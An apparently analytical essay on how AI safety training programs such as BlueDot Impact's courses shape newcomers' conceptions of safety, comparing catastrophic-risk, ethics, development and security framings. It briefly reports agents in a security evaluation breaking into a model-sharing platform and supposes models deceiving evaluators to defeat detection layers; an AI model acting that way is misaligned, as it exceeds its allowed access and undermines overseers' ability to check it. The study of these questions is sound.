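# How training programs spread particular conceptions of what AI safety means

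## The programs and the four conceptions of AI safety they teach

AI safety is a field of research and policy work that aims to prevent harm from artificial intelligence. It is young and has few university departments, so newcomers come from backgrounds such as software engineering, physics, law and the civil service, and many of them go through a training program. People in the field use the term "field-building" for the deliberate effort to enlarge it through courses, fellowships, grants and events. Governments and aid agencies, which run their own programs, use the term "capacity building". Besides skills and contacts, a program gives people a conception of AI safety, meaning a view of which harms from AI count as safety problems, who is at risk and what work reduces the risk.

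### What happens in the programs

Reading courses with a facilitator require the least commitment. At BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that runs some of the largest, participants read for two or three hours a week, then spend two hours online discussing the material with about eight others and an expert who leads the discussion. The courses are free and take 25 to 30 hours, over five days or five weeks. Student groups run similar programs on campus. *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), from the MIT student group MAIA, is an eight-week reading group with no work outside the weekly meeting. A university course for credit requires more, usually a full term with graded work, and the student pays tuition.

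Coding bootcamps such as ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, are for people who can already program. ARENA brings engineers to London for four or five weeks to prepare them for work on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. Applicants need to know Python and some linear algebra, calculus and probability. According to cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), an independent directory, the organizers pay for travel, visas, accommodation and meals, and anyone who isn't admitted can work through the public curriculum alone.

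In a mentored research fellowship, participants produce a piece of research under someone more experienced. LASR Labs, also in London, puts fellows into small teams for thirteen weeks to take one project from first idea to publication, and pays each fellow £15,000. MATS, the best-known of these fellowships, is similar and runs for twelve weeks.

Policy programs prepare people for jobs in government and think tanks, sometimes by placing them there. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy runs a three-month fellowship for people who want policy roles, one of several that 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* recommends. 80,000 Hours is a careers-advice organization with roots in effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and was an early funder of work on catastrophic AI risk. Policy fellows seldom pay to take part. The cleverhack directory, which lists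 only programs that are free, cover costs or pay a stipend, has a section of policy tracks.

Serving officials get their training at work, and an employer or donor pays for it. Some of it comes from the same organizations that teach everyone else. In 2023, BlueDot was teaching the British policymakers responsible for drafting AI regulation, as its co-founder Bernardi (2023) recounts in *Jamie Bernardi: since St John's*.

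### Four framings and one chatbot

80,000 Hours uses "AI safety" for any work that reduces catastrophic risk from AI. In this catastrophic-risk framing, safety means preventing very large harms from advanced AI, such as loss of human control, engineered pandemics or a seizure of power. The most extreme case is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

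In the ethics framing, safety means preventing harms to people and groups from AI in use, such as discrimination, surveillance and decisions nobody is accountable for. This stretches the meaning the word had in system safety, where engineers spent decades reducing physical harm to people, property and the environment. *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and Stoneham, 2025) describes growing pressure to include the ways AI systems reproduce systemic harms. The White House had already done so in its 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which put discrimination and bias under the principle of safe and effective systems, as *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) points out. But some people who care about these harms don't want the label. When US Vice President Kamala Harris called in November 2023 for attention to "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity down to threats to individuals,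 *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* (Chen, 2023) remarked that the speech still anchored policymaking to "safe AI".

The development framing focuses on poorer countries, where the main danger may be exclusion from AI's benefits or dependence on foreign systems. In the security framing, safety means protecting states, infrastructure and the AI systems themselves from hostile actors.

A hypothetical case shows how much these conceptions differ. Suppose a poor country's health ministry signs a contract with a foreign company for a chatbot that answers patients' questions by phone about what a symptom might mean, what dose of a medicine to take, and when to see a nurse.

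Someone with the catastrophic-risk framing will probably focus on the model underneath the chatbot rather than on the ministry. They will want to know whether the same model could help somebody design a pathogen, whether it pursues what its developers intended, and whether the developers would know if it didn't. They care about a wrong dose as anyone would, but they don't see preventing one as the field's purpose. In their view, the people to train are machine-learning researchers and a smaller number of policy specialists, most of whom will work near the company or its regulator, far from the clinic.

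People with the ethics framing see the problem in the clinic. They ask whether a woman who speaks a minority language gets advice as good as a man who speaks the official one, who reads the transcripts, and where she can complain if the advice hurts her. In their view, training should go to auditors, lawyers, journalists, patients' groups and the officials who drew up the contract.

An official who thinks in terms of development may fear most that the contract will fall through and patients will still have nobody to ask. The next worst outcome is that the contract succeeds but leaves the ministry unable to run its clinics without a supplier that sets the price, keeps the data and may lose interest in a small market. This official wants local engineers who can build or adapt such a system, and civil servants who know how to negotiate for one.

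A security specialist will notice that a whole country's medical questions are now stored on a server abroad. Criminals could steal them, and a hostile government could tamper with the answers or cut off the service during a dispute. The ministry needs security engineers and hospital staff who can recognize an attack.

The same event often counts as a different problem under each of the four framings. If the chatbot gives bad doses to speakers of one language, that can be classed as discrimination, a lack of local data and engineers, or a small alignment failure. It is a security matter only if somebody caused it. Remedies can also conflict. Downloading a model and running it on its own machines frees the ministry from the supplier and keeps the records at home, which helps with both dependence and security. But users can more easily remove the safeguards from a downloadable model, which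 worries people concerned about engineered pandemics.

Few programs teach only one conception of AI safety. The fellows introduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* (2026) will work on how government evaluates advanced models, protections against biological threats, and the workforce needed to keep AI safe. Their work covers at least two of the conceptions.

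### Could one definition cover them all?

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) think a very simple definition is close to correct. On what they call The Safety Conception, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. This includes work on both biased software and extinction, since the size of the harm, its timing and the research method don't matter.

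Harding and Kirk-Giannini suspect that many safety researchers would agree with the simple account if asked. They find versions of it in an influential 2016 research agenda by Dario Amodei and colleagues, in the US AI Safety Institute's description of itself and in the opening of the Wikipedia article on AI safety. Following the philosopher Sally Haslanger, they distinguish a group's manifest concept, which its members believe they are applying, from its operative concept, which determines how they actually use the word. Their complaint is that two trends are pulling the operative concept of AI safety away from the simple account.

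One habit is to treat safety as wholly or mainly about catastrophe from future systems. The same Wikipedia article describes the field as particularly concerned with existential risk. A 2021 paper by researchers at Berkeley, Google and OpenAI defines the field with an "emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". The welcome page of the AI Alignment Forum, a site where safety researchers discuss their work, gives the danger that misaligned AI poses to civilization as the main reason the site exists. *Alignment and safety part one*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes "AI safety" as current shorthand for existential safety, even though the term covers more. These quotations show that prominent people and organizations talk this way, but not how many of the field's ordinary members do.

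The other trend is to treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, the discipline that identifies hazards in a designed system, estimates their likelihood and manages the risk. Some of its advocates hope that a common method will bring ethics researchers and catastrophe researchers together. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that if the method defines the field, a good deal of accepted safety work would be excluded because it is not engineering. Examples include Nick Bostrom's argument that agents with very different goals would all have reason to accumulate resources, and a proposal to license models according to the computing power used to train them.

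The two philosophers think the best concept of AI safety would explain why the field's typical projects belong together and would help reduce harm. On the first, they point out that most technical safety work consists of experiments on existing models and has no special tie to catastrophe. A language model writes hate speech for the same reason it writes bomb-making instructions, which is what was in its training text. On the second, they imagine two teams that run much the same experiment on a present-day model, but only one adds the premise that the result will carry over to more powerful future systems. In a field organized around catastrophe, only that team can call its work safety research, and it will tend to be the team that already believed in the catastrophic framing. The philosophers call this gatekeeping. They also worry that companies could talk about far-off dangers while resisting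 effective regulation.

Readers who fear catastrophe will object that a broader field would neglect the worst risks. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that work on catastrophe would lose only its automatic priority. It would still come first if it reduced more harm than other work, though they suspect it wouldn't.

Much of the argument in The Safety Conception rests on ranking projects by expected reduction in harm, and that basis is weaker than it looks. A field that ranks projects this way will reduce more harm than one that ranks them by something else, provided somebody can do the ranking. But the camps disagree about how to weigh a disputed chance of extinction against discrimination that happens every day. A funder who thinks extinction likely could accept The Safety Conception fully and keep funding the same projects.

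The definition also leaves out more than its breadth suggests. Harding and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge that questions about legitimate power, justice for people whom AI has already harmed, and the use of AI to help people flourish are mostly not about reducing harm, and so are not about safety. This leaves out part of the ethics framing. It also seems to leave out half of the development framing, since a clinic that never gets the chatbot has not been harmed by an AI system. Harding and Kirk-Giannini recommend that research on social and catastrophic harms appear at the same venues, that AI companies not keep separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and that funders support work that never mentions catastrophe. These recommendations would do little for an official worried about exclusion.

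### From forum posts to courses

Before 2021, newcomers to work on catastrophic risk had little guidance. The founders of BlueDot Impact remember ideas "scattered across the internet", with no courses, no career paths and few people to talk to. They have an interest in remembering a gap they went on to fill, but other people's accounts are consistent with theirs. Bernardi needed four years to reach the front of the field by himself. An earlier attempt at a course, RAISE, had failed. In November 2021 its organizer, toonalfrink, added a note to *RAISE post-mortem* on why a new course from Cambridge was doing better. The note mainly credited the Cambridge organizers' use of existing teaching materials, which RAISE had tried to write itself, rather than money or senior staff.

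That course came out of a reading group where newcomers couldn't follow the technical papers and didn't come back, while the regulars kept explaining the same basic ideas. Richard Ngo, then a PhD student at Cambridge, put together a curriculum. Between January and March 2021, the organizers, who came from the city's effective altruism group, tested it on ten leaders of AI safety groups elsewhere, partly so that those ten could lead later rounds. By that autumn, when Ngo published *AGI safety fundamentals curriculum and application* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can do), a single round had about 150 participants and 25 facilitators. Using existing readings made the course possible, but it probably also passed on the outlook of the people who wrote them, who were mostly worried about catastrophe.

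The 2022 round drew 450 applications and cost the organizers roughly £440 a student, according to BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact*. BlueDot became a separate organization that August, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Bernardi says he had expected AI safety to remain a niche well into the 2020s. BlueDot Impact's *About us* lists 400 participants in 2022, 900 in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024, with more than 10,000 in total by 2026, though these figures include courses on governance and biosecurity. ChatGPT's release can't explain all of this growth, because BlueDot's funding also grew steeply over the same years.

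By then, AI ethics had developed independently of the Cambridge reading group. Researchers studying algorithmic bias held the first Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency in 2018, and teaching on the subject grew around their community. Governments built programs more closely tied to digital skills and economic development. Governments and AI safety researchers met in November 2023 at the first international AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park. In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

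### How many people work in the field

According to 80,000 Hours, a few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017, and more than a thousand did by 2025. *How many people are working directly on reducing existential risk from AI?* (2023) estimated about 400, with a 90% confidence interval from 200 to 1,000, so such numbers are rough. The 2025 figure comes from a count of staff at just over a hundred organizations, with about 600 full-time equivalents in technical research and 500 in governance, policy and advocacy.

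The total depends on the conception of safety behind it. This total includes the AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which work largely on AI's present effects on society, but it isn't meant to cover ethics researchers in general. It also misses academics who study safety without calling it that, and probably a number of Chinese groups. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition would give a far larger total.

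Even so, the programs train many people relative to the size of the field. Two field-building organizations, Kairos and Constellation, estimate that programs will train around 2,000 AI safety research fellows and about 300 other fellows in 2026, according to 80,000 Hours. That is roughly twice as many people as the 2025 count found in the whole field, though not all of them will stay and some will take more than one fellowship.

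## Theories of how training passes on a conception

Programs that train so many newcomers could shape much of what the field comes to believe. Four older theories of how people become experts describe ways this might happen. These theories concern physics laboratories, environmental treaties and large companies, so applying them to safety programs is an extrapolation.

### Learning to recognize a problem

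In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn (1962) argued that ordinary research depends on commitment to a paradigm. He used the word both for the whole outlook that a scientific community shares and for the solved problems its members learn from. In a postscript to the second edition, he called the solved problems exemplars and made them central to his account of training.

Kuhn observed that physics students often read a chapter, understand it perfectly and then can't do the problems at the end. They know that force equals mass times acceleration, but they can't look at a pendulum or a gyroscope and pick out the forces, masses and accelerations. The difficulty usually goes away when they notice that a problem resembles one they have already solved. Scientists make discoveries in the same way. Galileo learned to see a ball rolling down one slope and up another as a kind of pendulum.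 Huygens treated a real pendulum as a collection of Galileo's idealized ones, and Daniel Bernoulli then worked out how fast water leaves a hole in a tank by treating the water as Huygens's pendulum. All three problems fall under one law, "Actual descent equals potential ascent", which means very little to anyone who hasn't worked through cases like these. From such work, students learn to see situations as alike, often without being able to say in what respect.

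In a safety program, the exemplars would be the exercises and the papers that teachers hold up as models. Someone who spends a month looking for hidden flaws in small language models gets used to seeing a safety problem as a defect inside a model, while someone who spends the month auditing a welfare system for bias gets used to looking at how the system treats claimants. Both could accept Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad definition of safety, but they would still start by examining different aspects of the health ministry's chatbot. If Kuhn is right, exercises should change people more than definitions do, so a bootcamp should change its participants more than a reading group with the same outlook does.

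If Kuhn is right, training also narrows what people work on. He thought scientists prefer puzzles, meaning problems they can expect to solve with the tools they have. A paradigm can "insulate the community from those socially important problems" that don't take this form. His examples of pressing problems that may not be puzzles were a cure for cancer and a lasting peace. In AI safety, a graduate who knows how to measure a model's dishonesty may never ask who should have the authority to deploy it, even if they never decided that the question was unimportant.

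Kuhn called scientific education "narrow and rigid", though he also thought it immensely effective. Science students learn mostly from textbooks, which present the current view as settled. Students of history, philosophy and the social sciences read original works by authors who disagree with one another, and have to judge between them. By this reasoning, graduates of a safety course that assigns authors from rival camps should at least know what each camp thinks.

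AI safety isn't a settled science, and its researchers still argue about what the field is. Kuhn would have seen this as typical of a field with competing schools, and in the postscript he allowed that each school has something like a paradigm of its own. So his theory could apply separately to the catastrophe researchers and the ethics researchers. It is weaker as evidence about individuals, because Kuhn relied on history and on psychological examples, such as pictures that suddenly look different, and didn't measure what students believed before and after a course. His use of history and psychology made philosophers' negative response worse, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*.

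While exemplars teach people which problems to work on, the sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina studied how researchers decide that they know something. Her 1999 book *Epistemic Cultures* defines an epistemic culture as the mix of arrangements in a field that "make up how we know what we know". Knorr and Reichmann's article *Epistemic cultures* (2015) uses the idea to challenge the belief that all the sciences produce knowledge in the same way. The 1999 book compares high-energy physics with molecular biology. Physicists in huge collaborations spend much of their time studying their own detectors to estimate how wrong a measurement might be. Molecular biologists work at the bench in small groups, and when a procedure fails they tend to vary it and try again without finding out why. A newcomer to either field picks up its standards largely by working there.

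If safety programs have epistemic cultures, their graduates will disagree about what counts as good evidence even when they agree about the harm. A researcher trained on model experiments may dismiss interviews with twenty patients as anecdotes, while one trained in fieldwork may doubt that a benchmark score applies to a real clinic. Researchers given the same reading list could also develop differently in a laboratory with plenty of computing power than in a seminar room. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues have studied AI safety as an epistemic culture.

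But Gläser and colleagues (2015), who reanalyzed Knorr Cetina's comparison and added cases of their own, concluded that what researchers do can usually be explained without culture. This is also a serious objection to cultural explanations of safety programs. Someone on a twelve-week fellowship may choose experiments on small models simply because they are cheap and quick. One could test whether culture adds anything by giving graduates of different programs the same money and time and seeing whether they still choose different methods.

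### From the program into government and other organizations

The political scientist Peter Haas studied what happens when experts with a common outlook advise governments. *Introduction* (Haas, 1992), the opening article of a journal issue on expertise and international policy, defined an epistemic community as a network of recognized experts who share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging knowledge, and a policy project. A profession usually lacks the shared values, so economists as a whole are not an epistemic community, though the Keynesians among them could be. An interest group may share values and aims without agreeing on causes. In the international disputes over whaling, the whale biologists formed an epistemic community, unlike the industry's managers or the environmental campaigners.

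Officials turn to such a community when they are uncertain, often after a crisis. Its members explain what is causing the problem, rule out some options and help write the policy. Some take posts in advisory and regulatory bodies, where their influence can outlast the crisis. Training matters to Haas partly because it gives members credentials that help them get a hearing, and those credentials also keep other people out.

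A policy fellowship that worked like this would give its graduates a shared diagnosis and a way to reach officials. Graduates working for different governments would recommend similar measures and keep recommending them even when their employers preferred something else. Their influence would jump after a shock such as the release of ChatGPT. A list of alumni in government jobs can't show that any of this happened. Haas recommends comparing countries and organizations where a community was active with others where it wasn't, examining policy before, during and after its involvement, and identifying the plausible alternatives that its influence ruled out.

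It isn't clear how much agreement the theory requires. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, found that the American experts who developed nuclear arms control were several factions with common ground against various rivals. By that standard, people who fear loss of control and people who fear hostile states might already form one epistemic community, even though they would train newcomers quite differently. There is also little research to go on. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complained that most studies had focused too narrowly on groups of scientists. The AI safety network also includes software engineers, donors and civil servants.

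Many graduates go to companies, nonprofits and universities instead. In *The iron cage revisited* (2000, a reprint of their 1983 paper), the sociologists DiMaggio and Powell tried to explain why organizations in the same field become more alike even as the people in them try to change them. Coercive isomorphism happens when a government or another powerful body puts pressure on organizations. Mimetic isomorphism happens when organizations that are unsure what to do copy others. Normative isomorphism comes from the professions. People with the same education and professional networks bring the same idea of good work to different employers, and those employers tend to hire from the same few places. They add that becoming alike doesn't necessarily make organizations more efficient. According to Stanford GSB's *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*, their paper also encouraged research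 on how hiring and staff moves change an industry.

If a government institute, a company's safety team and a think tank all recruit from the same two fellowships, then on this theory they should drift towards the same research agenda and conception of safety, even though nobody told them to and nobody has shown that the agenda works best. But they would also converge if they depended on one funder, or if they all copied the laboratory they most admired. If organizations that share a funder but hire from different programs are just as alike, shared training probably isn't the cause.

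### Selection, training and retention

These theories mostly concern people already inside a community. Kuhn himself said that how a community chooses its members was one of the questions that badly needed study. Graduates of a safety program might share a conception of safety that most of them held before they arrived.

A selection effect is a difference between graduates and other people that existed before the program, because of who applied and got in. A training effect is a change in beliefs or skills that the program caused. A retention effect arises later, when people with certain views leave the field and others stay.

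In an invented example, a fellowship receives 1,000 applications, and 300 of the applicants hold view V, for instance that loss of human control is the most important risk from AI. The program admits 12% of the applicants who hold V and 3% of the rest, so 36 fellows hold V and 21 don't. That means 63% of the fellows hold V when the program starts. During the program, 7 more fellows come to accept V, which raises the share to 43 of 57, or 75%. Over the next few years, 80% of the graduates who hold V stay in the field, compared with 40% of those who don't. On average, that leaves 34.4 people with V and 5.6 without, so 86% of the graduates still in the field hold V.

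The share rose from 30% among applicants to 86% among the researchers who stayed. Selection contributed 33 of those 56 percentage points, training 12 and retention 11. Someone who compared only the applicants with the researchers who stayed might credit training with the whole increase.

Admissions staff may have selected for V without asking about it, by rewarding familiarity with the safety literature, which people who already hold V are more likely to have read. People who think the program's main worry is silly are also unlikely to apply. The example leaves out this self-selection, so it understates how much selection makes fellows differ from the general public.

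Persuasive teaching can have a small effect when a program mainly admits people who already agree with it, because few are left to persuade. If the program had chosen its 57 fellows at random, about 30% would have held V at the start. The same teaching, which persuades one in three of those who don't already hold V, would have raised the share to 53%, a gain of 23 points instead of 12.

The ranking of the smaller effects depends on the measure too. Percentage points are harder to gain as a share approaches 100%, so an alternative is to compare odds, the number of people with V for each person without it. Selection multiplies the odds by 4 (12% divided by 3%), retention by 2 (80% divided by 40%), and training by about 1.8. Selection still has the largest effect, but retention's effect now exceeds training's.

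Haas's account suggests why retention might matter in a community of policy experts. He expected members to withdraw from the policy debate if new findings undermined their beliefs about causes, and he thought institutional ties and moral support from colleagues discourage members from recanting. In both cases the people still in the debate go on agreeing with one another, so their agreement is weak evidence that the belief has survived a serious test.

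### Persuaded by the evidence

The seven fellows who changed their minds may have been right to. They may have read the research, found it convincing and drawn the same conclusion as others who had read it. Medical students finish their training with more uniform beliefs about infection than they started with, mainly because the evidence on infection is good. Views on AI risk could converge for the same reason.

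Kuhn accepted that scientists have good reasons, such as accuracy and simplicity, for choosing one theory over another. But he denied that these reasons settle the choice by themselves, because people who accept all of them can weigh them differently and each side argues from within its own paradigm. He also distinguished persuasion from conversion. A physicist who met relativity in middle age might be fully persuaded of it and still be unable to think in its terms. Similarly, some safety fellows may agree with V on a questionnaire but choose the same projects they would have chosen anyway, so a survey could miss the difference between persuasion and conversion.

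Haas thought that expert consensus may grow more accurate over time but is not the same as truth. He notes that in the dispute over the ozone layer, atmospheric scientists who worked for a company kept to their scientific beliefs despite its immediate economic interests. The evidence apparently mattered more to them than their employer's needs. But the case is a poor test of whether evidence also outweighs peer pressure, because other scientists in their field were drawing the same conclusions and would have pushed them the same way.

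To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to vary peer pressure while keeping the evidence the same. They could give everyone on a course the same readings, then randomly assign people to discussion groups, some made up mostly of people who hold V and others mostly of sceptics. If evidence matters more, the groups should finish with similar views. If social pressure matters more, each group should move towards its own majority's view. The readings would need to cover the main arguments on both sides, because otherwise a group might move only because it heard better arguments in discussion. An anonymous survey some months later would help show whether people had changed their minds or were just going along with their group.

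Some participants could also read strong studies in favor of V while others read weak ones with the same conclusion. People who respond to evidence should shift further toward V after reading the strong studies, whereas people who follow the group should shift about as far in both cases. Even if participants clearly responded to the evidence, that wouldn't show that V is true, since the program chose the readings and might have left out the best work against V.

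Some kinds of evidence on safety programs can show only one of the three effects, and others only their combined result.

| Evidence | Selection | Training | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syllabuses and program documents | Stated criteria only | What was taught, not what people came to believe | No |
| Admissions data | Yes, if they record the views of accepted and rejected applicants | No | No |
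| Surveys before and after a program | Only if rejected applicants also answer | Partly, since views may change for other reasons | No |
| Experiments with random assignment | No | Yes | Only with long follow-up |
| Funding and career records | No | No | Yes, if linked to graduates' views |
| First-hand accounts | Suggestive | Suggestive | Suggestive, if people who left are included |
| Publication counts | Combined result only | Combined result only | Combined result only |

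## What catastrophic-risk courses teach: evidence from syllabuses

A syllabus is the most direct record of what a program teaches. BlueDot's introductory course is the best one to follow over time, because thousands of people take it and other groups copy it. Landes (2026) explains in *Running Versions of BlueDot Impact's Courses (2026)* that anyone may reuse BlueDot's reading lists, exercises and discussion guides if they credit the source and rename their version. One adaptation is *AGI Strategy for Leaders in Government*, a five-week series for policymakers and government staff.

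According to one of BlueDot's co-founders, whoever writes a curriculum is "framing the problems in your field as you see them", and a good choice of readings helps to get everyone "singing from the same hymn sheet". The co-founder saw this as an advantage of courses, since people who have encountered the same ideas can discuss them more easily and critics have something specific to criticize. But it also gives one designer a lot of influence over newcomers. The co-founder says most of them had read only a book or a few blog posts about AI safety before they applied.

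### From Ngo's curriculum to the alignment course

Richard Ngo's curriculum of late 2021 ran for eight weeks, with groups of four to six people meeting for 90 minutes each week. The first half of the course was about why AGI might be dangerous. The central argument, in week 2, had three parts. It is hard to write a reward that captures what people want from a complex task (the problem of outer alignment). Even a system trained on the right reward may end up pursuing some other goal (inner alignment). And almost any goal would give a capable system reasons to survive and gather resources (instrumental convergence). Week 3 covered how such a system could cause a catastrophe, and weeks 4 to 6 covered technical research that might prevent one. Governance had a single week with about two hours of core reading, including a funder's account of its own grants.

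The curriculum also introduced agent foundations, the mathematical theory of idealized agents, which its supporters see as the basic science of alignment. In 2021, the subject took up 55 of the 115 minutes of core reading in week 6. A later version, Ngo's *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum*, put it in week 7 with governance and careers. Reynolds's *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)* (2023) records governance as the default that week and agent foundations as the alternative. The outline in BlueDot Impact's *Agent foundations* (2023) gives the subject its own unit, the only one without a reading time.

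By March 2024, the course had dropped agent foundations. BlueDot Impact's *Template Session Plan* (2024) has seven teaching sessions. The first two, on the near future of AI and what AI safety is, condense what had been three weeks of argument about AGI and its goals. The next three cover techniques for current models, and the last two cover technical governance and how to contribute.

In a note for participants in the June 2024 round, BlueDot Impact explained that an eight-week part-time course can't cover everything. It listed agent foundations among several subjects left out and described most of the course as fairly empirical work on existing kinds of AI. Lack of room can't fully explain the omissions, because the June round had one more session than the March round. BlueDot Impact (2024) gave that session to adversarial robustness (making models hard to trick), machine unlearning (removing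 dangerous knowledge from them) and AI control (keeping a model in check even if it is misaligned). The organizers wrote that these were active research areas, that participants had asked for them, and that they mattered for preventing both misuse and loss of control. They also liked the idea of having eight sessions, like most of their other courses.

One organizer who wanted to start a separate course on the theory still thought BlueDot's decision to cut it was reasonable. If powerful AI might arrive soon, slow theoretical work is less pressing, and many beginners would wonder why they were learning it. So the cut probably reflects a judgment about which research would be useful in time, and beginners who took the new course never had to consider that judgment.

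### The 2025 redesign

BlueDot Impact made its next big change after OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. The model's results in coding, mathematics and reasoning surprised even experts, and BlueDot concluded that its courses weren't comprehensive enough for what was coming. Its staff interviewed more than 50 people from the AI safety community about how soon AI could pose major risks, how costly it would be to control, how quickly its capabilities would reach bad actors, whether it would help attackers or defenders more, and how much evidence governments would need before they acted.

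The interviewees disagreed about strategy. Those who worried most about bad actors tended to favor central government control over training and deployment. Others feared concentrated power and preferred decentralized AI and a society better able to absorb shocks. But BlueDot had looked for its experts inside the AI safety community and asked them how to deal with major risks from advanced AI. Interviews like these could improve a course on catastrophic risk, but BlueDot was unlikely to learn from them that discrimination or exclusion deserved a unit.

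BlueDot settled on "defence in depth", an idea from nuclear power and aviation. Engineers who expect any single safeguard to fail sometimes put several independent ones behind one another. The 2025 plan had five layers:

1. Prevent rogue, hostile or unsafe actors from training dangerous models.
2. Detect what models can do before they cause harm.
3. Constrain models that have dangerous capabilities.
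4. Withstand the attacks that get through, for example with better biosecurity.
5. Adapt to a world with AGI, through economic reform and new forms of governance.

The approach depends heavily on the layers being independent. If three layers each miss one threat in ten and fail independently, only one threat in a thousand gets past all of them, but if the same weakness defeats all three, one in ten could get through. A model that can deceive its evaluators might defeat both detection and constraint, so five layers may protect much less than they appear to.

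BlueDot expected fierce disagreement about what counts as "dangerous", but it took the need for the layers as given and wrote that the debate should be about "how thick each one should be". The fifth layer widened the course's conception of safety by including broad prosperity and calling for economists and philosophers as well as engineers. It was also the part of the plan closest to the development framing.

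### A tally of the spring 2026 course

The redesign produced a course called AGI Strategy. The outlines that BlueDot Impact used in March and April 2026, in *Start Contributing* and *Racing to a Better Future*, give estimated times for nearly every part. The table leaves out two hours of optional advice in the last unit.

| Part of the course | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Unit 1: the race to AGI and what future to aim for | 130 |
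| Unit 2: what drives AI progress | 175 |
| Unit 3, shared part: mapping and ranking the threats | 90 |
| Unit 3, option: power concentration | 50 |
| Unit 3, option: gradual disempowerment | 85 |
| Unit 3, option: catastrophic pandemics | 45 |
| Unit 3, option: critical infrastructure collapse | 85 |
| Unit 4: defences | 135 |
| Unit 5: choosing a focus and making a plan | 165 |

The four options total 265 minutes. Power concentration and gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence as AI takes over their roles, account for 135 minutes (51%), and pandemics and infrastructure collapse account for the other 130. A sudden takeover by misaligned AI, the main fear in Ngo's curriculum, has no option of its own, although the readings everyone shares include "AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined".

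The time given to each topic doesn't reliably show what BlueDot thinks is most important. Infrastructure collapse gets almost twice as long as pandemics, but that may only mean its readings are longer. Someone who takes a single option spends between 12 hours 20 minutes and 13 hours on the whole outline, and more than a fifth of that time deciding what to do next. A course with that much career planning is clearly meant to recruit people as well as inform them.

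Two of the five layers from the 2025 plan, "Detect" and "Adapt", no longer have a heading. The second of the remaining layers, which is about constraining dangerous capabilities, may have absorbed "Detect". "Adapt", the part of the plan that dealt with prosperity, has no obvious successor among the defences in Unit 4, but the readings on gradual disempowerment present some of its subject matter as a threat.

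### The September 2026 version

By late September, the third unit of BlueDot Impact's *Start Contributing* covered loss of control, authoritarianism and biological misuse, followed by a part that brought the arguments together. Loss of control had been added as a heading, and infrastructure collapse and gradual disempowerment no longer had their own. "Authoritarianism" is close in meaning to "power concentration", though the new word suggests governments more than a small group inside a company.

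The headings no longer use the word "option", so everyone probably now studies the same three threats. If so, BlueDot's graduates have more in common than they did in the spring, when one person might have studied pandemics and another coups. A unit on strategies for the transition to AGI has also replaced "Defence in depth". It covers the technical challenge, pacing and alternative strategies, and objections.

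BlueDot gives no reasons for these changes in the outline. One addition is clearly a response to events, since the first unit now asks participants how to respond to the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. The evaluation group METR found that OpenAI agents taking part in a security evaluation had broken into the platform, which is used for sharing AI models. The incident may also be why loss of control got its own heading, but the only evidence is the timing. The September outline has no reading times, so the spring tally can't be repeated for it.

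### Discrimination, work and unequal access

AGI Strategy's reading lists include some material on the harms that matter most in the ethics and development framings, although its headings give no sign of this. In spring 2026, the lists for steering the race to AGI, for the shared threat material, and for the power concentration and gradual disempowerment options contained 20 different readings, 12 core and 8 optional.

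BlueDot Impact's *Pathways to Harm* includes readings about work. "The Intelligence Curse", a core reading on gradual disempowerment, argues that once AI can do most work, governments and companies will have less reason to invest in ordinary people. One of its two authors, Luke Drago, used to be BlueDot's governance specialist. An optional reading is about what happens when capitalism doesn't need workers anymore. Both treat job loss as a way for people to lose power, and none of the 20 titles is about pay, working conditions or the people who label training data. The March 2024 course had included an exercise on how AI would affect participants' own jobs.

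Unequal access to AI is harder to find in the syllabuses. The optional reading in BlueDot Impact's *Racing to a Better Future* is "The Intelligence Age", an essay in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warns that without enough infrastructure AI could become mostly a tool for rich people. This is a single remark, and Altman's remedy of building more infrastructure offers little to a health ministry that depends on a foreign supplier.

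None of the 20 titles mentions discrimination or bias, though a reading could discuss either without naming it in the title. The shared list in BlueDot Impact's *Pathways to Harm* covers catastrophic scenarios, bioterrorism, coups and, in an optional reading, cyberattacks. The power concentration list adds a summary of AI 2027, a detailed scenario about superintelligence.

### Three other courses

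The narrow range of harms could be a peculiarity of BlueDot's. Three other courses give some idea of whether it is.

At MIT, the MAIA reading group spends two of its eight weeks on outer and inner alignment, much as Ngo did. The overview in MAIA's *Threat Models* covers AI-enabled bioterrorism, cyberwarfare, gradual disempowerment and power concentration, and ends with a story about how these might unfold over the next few years. One week covers governance, including tort law, controls on computing power, US export controls on China and other tools for regulators. Between spring and summer 2026, the organizers updated the week on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, with newer techniques but left the description of the threats unchanged.

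The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, built its course on *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, a 2024 textbook by its director, Dan Hendrycks. The book opens with four sources of catastrophe: malicious use, an AI race, accidents in organizations and rogue AI. It also has a section on fairness, which covers bias in AI systems, and one on how the benefits of AI and access to it should be distributed, so an introductory course on catastrophic risk can include these subjects. But the book covers fairness in its part on ethics and society, separately from its part on safety, and a student could learn a good deal about discrimination from it without coming to see discrimination as a safety problem.

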